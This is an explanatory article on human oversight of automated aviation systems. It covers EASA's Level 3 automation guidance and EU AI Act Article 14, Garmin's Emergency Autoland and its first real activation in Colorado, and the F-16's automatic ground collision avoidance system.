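This arrangement depends on the alert, and a system that raises its own alerts can do so only for problems it detects. Suppose the software on one of the cargo drones misidentifies a pond as a landing pad with high confidence. It sends no alert, and the drone lands in the water even though the supervisor had a working override. This resembles level 9 on the ten-level scale of Sheridan and Verplank, where the computer decides whether to inform the human. At Level 2, a person watching the camera picture might well have spotted the pond.

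Alerts can also arrive faster than one person can handle them. Suppose each alert takes the supervisor two minutes, and a thunderstorm sets off alerts from five of the twelve drones at once. The supervisor won't get to the fifth drone for eight minutes. Until then it operates unsupervised, much as a 3B system would, though it is still classified as 3A. The company could reduce the problem by employing more supervisors or designing the drones to circle safely while they wait, but an inspector would need to know about the queue to ask for either.

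The operator's limited role also makes it harder to decide who is accountable. EASA noted in 2024 that it would have to consider this before writing guidance for Level 3. Its paper for the September 2026 conference still included it among the questions for regulators to ask: "Who remains responsible for the decision or action in the case of advanced automation?" It would be unfair to blame the supervisor for the drone in the pond, because no alert came. At 3B there is no operator to blame, so responsibility would presumably fall on the company that runs the system or the one that built it.

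### Remote and delegated oversight

EASA's latest thinking on Level 3 is in Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, a draft released in June 2026. EASA's announcement said advanced automation opens the way to new types of operation in which the operator is either "remotely present, or not present". The September conference paper uses slightly different wording, "limited or no real-time human end-user intervention". "Real-time" leaves room for people to intervene before or after the operation, for example by setting limits in advance or by grounding a fleet after reading its logs.

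According to mefby, the draft contains two new forms of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, as with the cargo drones. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system, which EASA calls an "operational oversight system", replaces the human monitor. mefby reports that EASA designed both to meet the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight.

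The runway robot could have a simple form of delegated oversight. A separate computer, with its own position sensor, compares the robot's location with the boundary of the closed runway. If the robot strays outside, the computer cuts power to the wheels, even if the operator isn't watching. The robot's main software cannot switch this computer off, and a fault in the robot's own sensor does not affect it.

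Such a computer would be good at catching errors its designers had anticipated. A person standing beside the runway would also notice smoke from a nearby hangar or an aircraft about to land on the wrong runway, and would probably stop the robot without a rule for it. EASA's aim, as mefby describes it, is to emulate a watchful human, which is more ambitious than checking a boundary. An overseer that could recognise unexpected dangers might also need machine learning, which would raise the question of how to oversee it.

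People in aviation do not yet agree on these questions. EASA (2025) scheduled a panel on human oversight at Level 3 for its AI conference in August 2025. It also published a survey in which aviation professionals considered eight hypothetical uses of AI. Their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds rejected at least one use. They also worried that people would lose skills as AI took over tasks. The survey covered AI in aviation generally, but this worry applies especially to remote oversight, where an operator may go months without intervening and then have to do it well.

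There is probably time to work out the details. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA predicted that 3A and then 3B would arrive gradually between 2035 and 2050. It expected drone companies to push for 3B sooner and commercial air transport to go through the levels in order.

### What Article 14 asks for

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many safety components of regulated products. According to SAIG's online guide to the article, the main requirement is that developers design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

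The fourth paragraph of the article has a list of what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
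- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A non-overridable system lacks the last two abilities, at least for some of its decisions. However, the system must enable people to do everything on the list only "as appropriate and proportionate".

The mention of a safe state matters in aviation because an aircraft in flight cannot simply halt, whereas a runway robot is usually safe when it stops moving. The aircraft's stop procedure would have to be something like a diversion to the nearest suitable airport. That could take half an hour, and the system itself might have to fly it. An operator who pressed the stop button would end the mission but still depend on the system during the diversion.

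### How Article 14 reaches aviation

Article 14 of the AI Act affects aircraft manufacturers indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139. The European Commission must now take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI in safety components. EASA drafts those rules. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA expected them to cover airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft.

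The phrase "take into account" probably gives the Commission some freedom to adapt Article 14 to aviation. For example, it could define a safe halt to suit an aircraft. It would be harder to argue that the Commission could leave out human oversight altogether.

As adopted in 2024, the Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, and to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for those products until August 2028 at the latest. For aviation, the date of the aviation rules matters more. EASA's only formal proposal so far stops at Level 2, so Article 14 does not yet have a date from which it will affect Level 3 systems, even indirectly. Aviation Week reported in 2021 that final rules for Level 3 were due by 2028, a deadline that now looks hard to meet.

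### Whether a non-overridable system can comply

The argument that it can comply starts from the words "as appropriate and proportionate", which lawmakers would not have needed if they had wanted a stop button on every high-risk system. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law-firm commentary from In Principle, similarly takes the phrase "where appropriate" as a sign that lawmakers did not mean to force every provider to build in constraints that keep a system responsive to its operator. The Act's preamble uses that phrase when it describes these constraints.

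The purpose of Article 14 supports this reading. Human oversight is supposed to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and sometimes an override would add to those risks. If the delivery drone's engine has failed above a street, a supervisor who mistakenly cancels the parachute could kill somebody, and there may be no time to correct the error. A company could argue that an override is not appropriate for this one decision, as long as people can oversee the rest of the flight. It would need evidence that the drone judges engine failures better than the supervisor.

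Other advisers read the article more strictly. Standard Intelligence, a vendor's guide to compliance, says every high-risk system needs a documented procedure that lets authorised staff stop it immediately. That is safe advice for a cautious company, but it gives little weight to the qualification.

A better argument that the system does not comply comes from the article's first paragraph, which requires that natural persons can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. The qualification applies only to the list of abilities in the fourth paragraph, and it would be odd to use the flexibility in that list to remove the duty it is supposed to implement. Proportionality can also work against the developer, because if oversight has to match the risk and the degree of autonomy, a highly autonomous system that could cause a crash needs more oversight.

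EASA's Guillaume Soudain told Aviation Week in 2021 that full oversight of the design phase was mandatory at all levels and that "None of these cases will fully escape human oversight". Engineers' checks before a system enters service are valuable, but they don't satisfy a law that requires people to oversee the system while it is running.

Both arguments are reasonable, and they mostly apply to different systems. The case for compliance is strong where a person supervises a system but cannot override a particular decision, as with the parachute, while the case against is strong where nobody oversees the system during use. The weather glider would have the most difficulty complying if it counted as high-risk, although a light glider over an empty ocean might not. The runway robot is somewhere in between, because its operator has a stop button, but it is hard to call the oversight effective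 without any alert or monitoring. The new line between 3A and 3B is close to the point where compliance becomes difficult, whether or not EASA had the Act in mind when it changed its wording in 2024.

Delegated oversight might allow 3B systems to comply. Its supporters could say that people still exercise the oversight, because they choose the limits, build the overseer and decide when to trust it. They could add that a technical overseer never gets bored and can react in a fraction of a second, so it may oversee more effectively than a tired supervisor. This is a serious point, because operators can perform poorly when they have little to do.

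Article 14 refers to natural persons, but the overseer is a machine. A machine that stops another machine may make it very safe without giving any person the ability to understand, monitor or interrupt it. If the overseer also uses machine learning, it may itself be a high-risk system that needs human oversight. The proposal is much easier to defend if the overseer assists a person. For the cargo drones, an independent monitor could check each landing site against a map and alert the supervisor about the pond, which would address the main weakness of remote oversight. If the overseer does not assist a person, delegated oversight probably needs either a broad reading of Article 14 or a change in the law.

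In its 2023 roadmap, EASA wrote that Level 3 would probably need to be divided further in the longer term to make room for autonomous products, which it did not expect until after 2050. It added that these products "may require an update" of Article 14 before anyone could use them. EASA was referring to products beyond Level 3B, so the remark was not an admission that non-overridable systems are illegal. It went on to prepare guidance for 3B under the existing law.

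Soudain's 2024 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, put 3A and 3B within the scope of the next Concept Paper. Above them, the slides add "Level 3C or 4", labelled "Autonomous AI", with a question mark and a note that EASA would work on that level only if Article 14 turned out to allow it for high-risk systems. EASA's February 2023 draft had used "Autonomous AI" for 3B. Moving the name up a level let EASA continue with 3B without waiting for a new law, but the slides do not explain what an autonomous product would do that a 3B system does not.

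## Garmin Autoland: landing when the pilot stops responding

While EASA works on its guidance for Level 3, many light aircraft already carry a system that can choose an airport, fly there and land without a pilot. Garmin, an American maker of cockpit electronics, designed Emergency Autoland for flights where nobody on board can fly the plane. A crash in October 1999 inspired the system, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. A Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure, and its two pilots stopped answering controllers. Nearly four hours later, the jet spun into the ground in South Dakota. All six people on board died.

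The system first received approval in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. Garmin intended it for aircraft that owners often fly themselves, with family or colleagues aboard but no second pilot.

### From the button to the runway

The simplest way to start Autoland is to press a guarded button that both the pilot and the passengers can reach. Passengers need no flying skill. Screens and a recorded voice explain what is happening, and passengers in the front have to keep their hands and feet off the controls, which move by themselves.

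Autoland can also start without anyone pressing the button. On the Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, it does so if the pilot touches none of the Garmin controls for long enough. According to King Air magazine (2023), a message appears after 20 minutes. A minute later it turns amber and a chime sounds, and 30 seconds after that it turns red and Autoland begins.

If the cabin loses pressure above 20,000 feet, the autopilot's emergency descent mode first turns the King Air 90 degrees to the left and takes it down to 15,000 feet, where the air is easier to breathe. If the crew take no action within a minute of levelling off, Autoland begins. Erratic flying is the remaining trigger. As AOPA's *hands off* explains, software nudges the controls when the aircraft banks too steeply or flies too fast or too slowly. If the pilot keeps resisting, the autopilot levels the wings, and if the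 pilot leaves it in that mode for long enough, Autoland takes over.

Autoland waits before it starts to manoeuvre so that somebody can cancel a mistaken activation. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) gives the wait as up to ten seconds after a button press and two minutes after an automatic activation. This resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the system acts unless a human vetoes it within a set time, so the aircraft still flies to an airport if the pilot is unconscious.

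Autoland looks for airports with a published satellite-guided approach within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter. It ranks them by factors such as runway length, wind, weather, terrain and fuel, and is unlikely to pick one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. Franklin (2021) explains in *Emergency Autoland*, written for EASA's general aviation community, that the system selects another airport if rain or snow at the chosen one gets too heavy.

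Meanwhile the system sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a mayday. It normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic, and then announces "pilot incapacitation", the airport, the runway and the minutes until landing. Near the airport it lowers the flaps and landing gear. It raises the nose just before touchdown, brakes along the centreline and, on the King Air, shuts down the engines once the aircraft slows below 5 knots.

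Autoland also has serious limits. It cannot detect other aircraft or follow a controller's instructions, and it won't abandon a landing even if a fire engine is parked on the runway. Some older software versions may choose a closed runway. According to *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration, an aircraft that loses its satellite signal keeps flying straight and doesn't try to land until the signal returns.

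### Cancelling it, and its place on EASA's ladder

A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time with one press of the autopilot key or the red disconnect button on the controls. The screen then shows passengers how to restart Autoland in case one of them pressed the button by accident, according to Garmin's launch announcement, published by AviationPros as *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*. Garmin tells buyers that the pilot can deactivate the system "at their discretion". Autoland does not check whether the person who cancels it is fit to fly.

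EASA's levels probably don't officially apply to Autoland, because the 2024 guidance ranks only systems that contain machine learning and The Air Current describes Autoland as deterministic. If EASA did rank Autoland, it would be Level 3, even though a flight with an alert pilot watching would look like Level 2A. The rank depends on the most a system can do, and Autoland can choose a destination and land with no capable person on board.

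Autoland would be Level 3A under EASA's 2021 wording, since the cockpit has a working cancel button. Level 3B fits better under the 2024 wording, because an unconscious pilot at the controls takes no part in the flight. Autoland's decisions are then non-overridable only because nobody can use the override, and they become overridable again as soon as a pilot recovers.

### Colorado, 20 December 2025

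Autoland was first used in an emergency on an aircraft with two pilots, both awake. The aircraft was a 1984 King Air B200, and a workshop had added Autoland to it in February 2025. It took off from Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. with no passengers. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, was moving it to another airport.

Buffalo River said the aircraft rapidly lost pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The pilots put on oxygen masks at once. The emergency descent mode and Autoland then "automatically engaged exactly as designed", the company said, and the crew decided to leave them on.

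This account omits a step. According to the FAA, Autoland checks for a response after an emergency descent and activates only if it gets none. If the system worked that way, two conscious pilots did not respond to the check. The company's statement doesn't make clear whether they ignored it on purpose or were too busy with masks, noise and ice to deal with it.

Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and began announcing pilot incapacitation over the radio. Meanwhile, one of the pilots was talking on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask, according to another pilot who heard the calls. Max Trescott, a podcaster flying nearby, recorded some of the transmissions. Niles reported in *New Recordings Include King Air Autoland Pilot Transmissions* that the recordings show the crew could not switch to the controllers' ordinary frequencies. Someone else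 on the frequency had to explain to the crew that the radio would stay locked unless they cancelled Autoland.

The tower controller therefore treated the King Air as an aircraft with no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway "if you can hear me", and held other traffic. The aircraft flew a wide descending circle and landed about 36 minutes after takeoff. *King Air autolands in Colorado*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), describes a fire service video in which two people with backpacks leave the aircraft while its propellers are still turning. Nobody needed treatment. Controllers told other pilots to expect the airport to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes.

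The automated message also misled people outside the control tower. ABC News first reported that the pilot was incapacitated, based on the radio recording, and later corrected the story in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025). The software had detected only a loss of pressure and a lack of response from the crew. A broadcast of "no response from pilot" would have been accurate and might have prompted the controller to try the emergency frequency.

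The FAA said it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, was gathering information to decide whether to investigate too. Neither appears to have published a finding since. The cause of the pressure loss remains publicly unexplained, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its account. The available account of their reasons comes from their employer.

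### Whether the crew should have cancelled

Buffalo River said the pilots left Autoland on because of cloud, mountains, ice, an unexplained failure and the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design. It said they watched throughout and were ready to take over. US rules allow the pilot in command to depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires.

The flight manual supplement for the King Air B200 limits Autoland to emergencies that result from pilot incapacitation. The limit has a technical basis. Airliners that land automatically in fog need two or three copies of key equipment, and their designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Garmin persuaded regulators to accept a lower standard for Autoland, but would not disclose which requirements they relaxed. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that losing the crew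 is a "post-catastrophic" event, after which the chances of a good outcome are already low.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Autoland crashes once in 100 emergencies, that an aircraft with an unconscious pilot and no Autoland always crashes, and that a healthy crew would crash once in 1,000 of the same emergencies. Autoland would then cut the risk of a crash a hundredfold when the pilot is unconscious, but would be ten times more likely to crash than a healthy crew. The real figures are unknown, and a shaken crew in icing cloud could do much worse than one in 1,000. Still, a crew who leave the system on are relying on equipment whose safety case was based on the assumption that they could not fly.

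Two of the operator's reasons, the unexplained failure and the ice, are also weaker than they look. Franklin warns that Autoland may not work in an aircraft with mechanical problems, so an unexplained failure is a reason to be cautious about using it. Autoland on the King Air inflates the rubber boots that break ice off the wings, but King Air magazine notes that it does not turn on the propeller heating.

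Two flight instructors, Joe and Deanna Casey, took different sides on this flight in the same magazine. In *He Says, She Says*, Joe Casey draws on the thousands of pressure-loss exercises he has run. He finds that the pilots who cope best take the controls and start descending before they touch the automation, while the worst begin by pressing buttons. He thinks this flight would have ended well without Autoland and refuses to call it a "save", though he knows of no rule the pilots broke. He worries mostly about the lesson others will draw from it.

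Deanna Casey says the pilots made a right decision, though not the only right one. They were in a noisy, frightening cockpit, and they left on a system that was already working. But she would probably have switched it off herself, and she expects future training to recommend that, because a crew in control can choose the airport and talk to the tower. The Caseys therefore hardly disagree about what to do next time. AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?* reports that opinion among pilots in general was split about evenly.

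The crew had a third option besides Autoland and flying by hand, the two that both sides tend to compare. They could have cancelled Autoland, kept the ordinary autopilot on, spoken to controllers and pressed the button later if they began to feel faint. In theory that looks like the best choice, but using the override this way requires a crew to know the system well, and this crew learned about the radio lock from a stranger in mid-flight. The manual supplement describes Autoland only in outline and does not mention that it cannot abandon a landing. A crew waiting for a malfunction might therefore have watched it descend towards a blocked runway, expecting it to climb away.

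According to The Air Current, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had gone wrong, whether or not they had the information to supervise it. That would be harsh. The design partly reflects what Garmin expected. Its engineers worried about frantic passengers interfering with the flight and thought less about what a conscious pilot would want to do. Straub said the company is "learning from this event". An obvious improvement would be to let a crew use the radio normally while Autoland flies.

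### Silence as evidence

No sensor in the system measures consciousness. Autoland infers incapacitation from other things, and each of them can mislead in both directions.

| What Autoland detects | Why a capable pilot might cause it | An incapacitated pilot it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No input for 20 minutes, then no reply to warnings | absorbed in another problem, or content to let the system continue | one who is confused but keeps pressing buttons |
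| Lost cabin pressure, then no reply | wearing a mask and busy | one who responds to the check while short of oxygen |
| Erratic flying, then no correction | disoriented in cloud, and glad of the help | one who faints while the autopilot is flying smoothly |

Pressure loss alone is especially weak evidence of incapacitation. In May 2023 the pilot of another King Air heard an explosion at 34,000 feet over the ocean off Florida. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, he put on his mask, declared an emergency, descended to 12,000 feet and landed normally, then found that the cabin door was missing. A system that treated every loss of pressure as incapacitation would have misclassified him. Asking the pilot for a response first is a simple way to avoid most such errors.

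A false alarm can close an airport, send out rescue crews unnecessarily and put an aircraft that cannot avoid others into busy airspace. It can also replace a competent pilot with less reliable equipment, as in the example above. But a competent pilot can cancel Autoland within seconds, which limits most of these harms.

When a pilot stops responding and no system takes over, people usually die. In June 2023 a Cessna Citation with an unresponsive pilot flew on autopilot for nearly two hours before crashing in Virginia, killing all four people on board. AVweb's *Hypoxia Likely Cause Of Deadly Cessna Citation Crash* reports that the NTSB blamed a probable lack of oxygen after an unexplained loss of cabin pressure. FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Crash That Prompted Panic, Killed 4* reports that fighter pilots who intercepted the jet saw its pilot slumped at the controls and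 the passengers motionless. The fighter pilots had much better evidence of incapacitation than any timer could provide, but they could not fly the Citation from outside.

Autoland is justified in acting on weak evidence because failing to take over from an incapacitated pilot is much worse than taking over from a healthy one. With the invented figures used earlier, taking over saves 99 flights in 100 when the pilot is unconscious, and loses 9 in 1,000 when the pilot is well and does not cancel. Taking over therefore saves more flights than it loses once the chance of incapacitation exceeds about 0.9%, so Autoland would be right to do it even if 99 of every 100 pilots who stopped responding were healthy.

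A pilot who cancels Autoland may still be impaired, because people short of oxygen often feel fine and may be confident and wrong. For this reason, a reader who commented on Niles's article argued that Autoland should be hard to override even when it activates by mistake. Another suggested a blood-oxygen sensor, which would come closer to measuring the impairment itself. Garmin instead treats a press of the button as recovery. This protects a healthy pilot from a mistaken activation, but it also means a confused pilot can switch off the system when they can't fly safely themselves. The US Air Force faced a similar problem with fighter pilots who lose consciousness in hard turns, where there are only a few seconds to act.

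The system may also respond too late. A pilot who has a heart attack just after adjusting the radio may be unconscious for 20 minutes before the first message appears. In cruise, this may do little harm to the aircraft because the autopilot holds its course, but it delays medical help. Close to the ground, 20 minutes is far too long, and the passengers would have to notice the problem and press the button. A shorter timer would catch more cases but also interrupt more healthy pilots, who would soon learn to silence the messages without thinking.

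### One landing in 2,500 aircraft

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, up from about 1,700 at the time of the Colorado flight. They spanned over 15 models, from piston aircraft to twin-engine jets. AVweb reports that nearly 250 of them received it after delivery. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counted only one recorded real-world activation.

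That activation is good evidence that the parts work together outside a test programme. The system safely landed an old aircraft after a real failure, in mountainous terrain and winter weather. A single landing is almost worthless as a measure of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of the same result. Garmin's test flights are a better measure, but test crews choose their conditions.

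The landing also did not test the central claim, because nobody on board was incapacitated. No passenger had to find the button, stay calm or keep clear of the controls. One recorded activation is also not enough to estimate how often Autoland starts by mistake. Garmin called the flight the first use "from start-to-finish" in an emergency, which doesn't rule out other activations that pilots cancelled early.

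Joe Casey used to call Autoland "a solution looking for a problem". He estimates that aircraft with the system had flown about 250,000 hours by December 2025 without anyone pressing the button in an emergency. If no pilot lost consciousness during those hours, the true rate of pilots losing consciousness could still be as high as about one in 83,000 hours, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Casey assumes a fleet of 2,500 aircraft that each fly 150 hours a year, which at that rate would have four or five cases annually. The rate may equally be far lower. A few more years of flying should narrow the range, if someone also records cancelled activations.

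### Airliners and the second pilot

On an airliner, the other pilot is better at detecting incapacitation than any of these systems. That pilot can notice slurred speech or a strange reply, ask a question, and take the controls within seconds. Airlines and manufacturers have nevertheless been interested in leaving one pilot at the controls during long cruises while the other rests, which would let airlines fly some long routes with smaller crews.

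EASA commissioned a study of this idea, which it calls extended minimum-crew operations, and of flights with only one pilot on board. The final report, published in 2025, concluded that, with current cockpits, one pilot at the controls could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as two. The main concerns included incapacitation, fatigue, the loss of cross-checking, and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

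If the pilot at the controls became incapacitated, a resting colleague could still land the aircraft. But a machine would first have to detect that the pilot had stopped functioning and wake the colleague, who would then have to reach the cockpit and work out what had happened while still half asleep. The pilot on duty might only have dozed off, and then a loud alarm would be enough. There is probably time for all this in a quiet cruise, but there may not be after a sudden loss of pressure.

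Garmin's case for relaxed standards would also be hard to apply elsewhere. It worked because Autoland adds a chance of survival to flights that would otherwise probably crash, without removing any existing protection. An airline that replaced a pilot with automation would be removing a protection passengers already have, so a regulator could reasonably demand the full airliner standard. Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for routine use from taxi to landing, told The Air Current that it is designing to the normal safety requirements for small aeroplanes and the existing standards for automatic landing.

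Airbus has tested the flying part of the task on a large jet, an A350-1000 test aircraft. Its subsidiary Airbus UpNext announced the trials of the system, called DragonFly, in January 2023. In a simulated emergency during cruise, the system selected an airport and a route, taking account of weather, terrain and restricted airspace, and could communicate with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. Airbus also tried automatic landing using cameras and other sensors, which could eventually allow such landings at airports without the ground equipment that airliners now need for them.

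DragonFly was a research project with test pilots on board, so it offers little evidence about how to detect that a crew is incapacitated. If its software uses machine learning to interpret the camera images, EASA's 2024 limit on critical items, which Autoland did not face, would probably keep it from landing a passenger jet, because an error in the last few seconds could destroy the aircraft.

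## F-16 ground collision avoidance: taking control from an unconscious pilot

A fighter pilot who faints in a steep dive may be seconds from the ground, whereas Autoland can wait twenty minutes before it treats a pilot's silence as a sign of trouble. For such dives, the US Air Force has the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that takes control of an F-16 just before it would crash, steers it away from the ground and returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Air Force began installing it in September 2014.

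### Why fighter pilots fly into the ground

In controlled flight into terrain, a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot does not see the danger or cannot avoid it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes.

An F-16 pilot can pass out during a hard turn. The Air Force calls this G-induced loss of consciousness, or G-LOC. In an 8 G turn, a pilot feels eight times heavier than normal, and blood drains from the brain towards the legs. Pilots resist this by tensing their muscles, controlling their breathing and wearing a suit that squeezes the lower body, but these measures can fail.

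A few seconds of incapacitation can kill a pilot. On 4 April 2018, a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, flew upside down at about minus 2 G and then pulled more than 8 G. He was incapacitated for about five seconds and came round one second before impact, according to *Air Forces Releases Report on Fatal Crash of Thunderbird 4* (2018). The Air Force investigation found that the negative G had lowered his tolerance for the positive G that followed.

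Other pilots are awake but have a false sense of which way is up, or are so focused on a target or overloaded with tasks that they lose track of their height.

The Air Force was slow to accept how common these accidents were. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, a version of the system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of its accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the earlier analysis had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots reacting too slowly or being incapacitated, with fewer from combat and mechanical faults. He estimated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft.

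### From terrain map to pull-up

The system runs in the background throughout a flight. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, and Shapiro describe the main steps:

1. The computer works out where the aircraft is and how it is moving, using satellite navigation and other data.
2. It looks up the shape of the ground ahead in a stored map. Engineers had to shrink the map data by a factor of 2,000 to 8,000 to make this practical, according to Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*.
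3. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain. The prediction has to allow for the recovery itself, because a diving jet keeps losing height until its nose comes level.
4. As the danger grows, two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other.
5. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G.
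6. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back.

### Why a warning comes too late

Most earlier systems on fighters only warned the pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) argued that cutting accidents much further would require systems that also fly the aircraft out of danger.

A simple calculation shows why. In May 2016 an F-16 with an unconscious student rolled into a 50-degree dive at more than 600 knots, according to Vice's *Watch this F-16's autopilot save an unconscious pilot's life*. At exactly 600 knots, a jet in such a dive travels 1,013 feet every second and loses 776 feet of height. Suppose that the ground is flat, the speed stays constant and the jet needs one second to roll upright. The height it then loses while pulling up is:

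height lost = (V² ÷ g) × ln[(n − cos γ) ÷ (n − 1)]

Here V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, γ is the dive angle and n is the strength of the pull in G. For a 5 G pull, the answer is about 2,700 feet. The roll adds 776 feet, so the jet must start its recovery by about 3,500 feet.

| Height above ground | Time to impact | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 7,400 feet | 9.5 seconds | a pilot who needs five seconds to respond can just recover |
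| 5,000 feet | 6.4 seconds | a pilot who responds within 1.9 seconds can recover |
| 3,500 feet | 4.5 seconds | only an immediate recovery will work |

Five seconds is a realistic time to allow for a pilot to respond. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, notes that regulators assume this response time for pilots instructed to avoid another aircraft. It also describes how Air Force flight testers judge intentional dives by alert test crews, based on the time left before the recovery has to begin. They treat more than eight seconds as routine and less than 2.5 seconds as high risk, and for anything under 1.5 seconds they require a well-tested and trusted automatic recovery system.

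Designers could set the warning at 7,400 feet, but pilots would then hear it during ordinary diving attacks and start to ignore it. It would also do little for a pilot who had just passed out, though radio calls sometimes help. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese F-16 pilot fainted in December 2025 and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 feet before a colleague's repeated calls roused him.

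### Do no harm, do not impede, avoid collision

The developers ranked three design priorities for Auto GCAS. The first is to do no harm, so the system must not throw the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger. The second is not to impede the pilot in flying low, firing weapons, fighting other aircraft or keeping close formation. The third is to avoid collisions.

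Preventing ground collisions is the system's whole purpose, but it ranks last among its priorities because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on most missions and are about to crash on almost none of them. A system with the opposite ranking would intervene constantly, and pilots would switch it off. The actual ranking means the system will allow some crashes. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in past records. This was a design goal applied to old accidents, and the rate in service could be lower.

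To find out what pilots would regard as interference, the developers had them fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Earlier projects had measured the limit as a height above the ground, but this team measured it in time. The system has to act within what the team calls a nuisance budget, the time between the moment when a pilot would no longer object to an automatic recovery and the last moment when the hardest pull-up would still clear the ground.

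Acting late reduces false activations because it rules out harmless explanations for a dive. The pilot of a jet diving steeply at 7,400 feet might be unconscious or might be lining up a target. At 3,500 feet, in the example above, a pilot who intended to pull out would already be doing so. The system therefore only has to predict that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and doesn't have to determine whether the pilot is conscious, which is the hardest part of Autoland's task.

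The system can wait so long because it pulls up hard. Certified civil autopilots generally command less than 2 G, and a 2 G pull from the same dive would use about 9,700 feet. But waiting leaves little height to absorb an error in the map or the prediction.

### The override and the off switch

A pilot can overrule Auto GCAS in two ways. Lyons and colleagues note that pilots can turn it on or off during operations, and Lockheed Martin confirms that it has a "pilot override function" but doesn't specify which control the pilot uses. Several pilots who woke up during a recovery have also added their own pull to it.

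The override survived partly because pilots wanted it. According to a description of the programme from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, pilots are adamant about having final authority. LeClair and colleagues, who want to bring the technology to light civil aircraft, also give an engineering reason for an override. They say a civil version must let the pilot disconnect it and take manual control at once, in case it activates by mistake and creates a hazard.

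A pilot who switches the system off before a flight or an exercise has plenty of time to think, but cancelling a recovery under way is much harder. Plane & Pilot reports that most recoveries take control for a second or less, and few people could notice a false activation, understand it and react in that time. When the pilot is unconscious, nobody is able to use the override, whereas the hard limits on Airbus airliners constrain even an alert pilot.

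The override is most dangerous when the pilot is awake but disoriented, because a pilot who feels sure that the aircraft is climbing may cancel the manoeuvre that would save it. LeClair and colleagues would let this pilot disconnect a civil system but would keep the visual warning on while the terrain remains a threat. This is a sensible compromise, although a pilot who has just cancelled the manoeuvre may not believe the warning either.

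### Test flights and saves

Before the Air Force put the system into service, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Shapiro. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* gives more than 2,000 recoveries for the same project, probably because it includes those that pilots started themselves with a related function. Even with no failures in 1,670 recoveries, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in 560, at the usual 95% confidence limit. The tests could not measure how often squadron pilots, flying unplanned manoeuvres over many years, would meet a case that nobody had tried.

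The first save came soon after installation began. Air Force Magazine reports that the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack at the last possible second.

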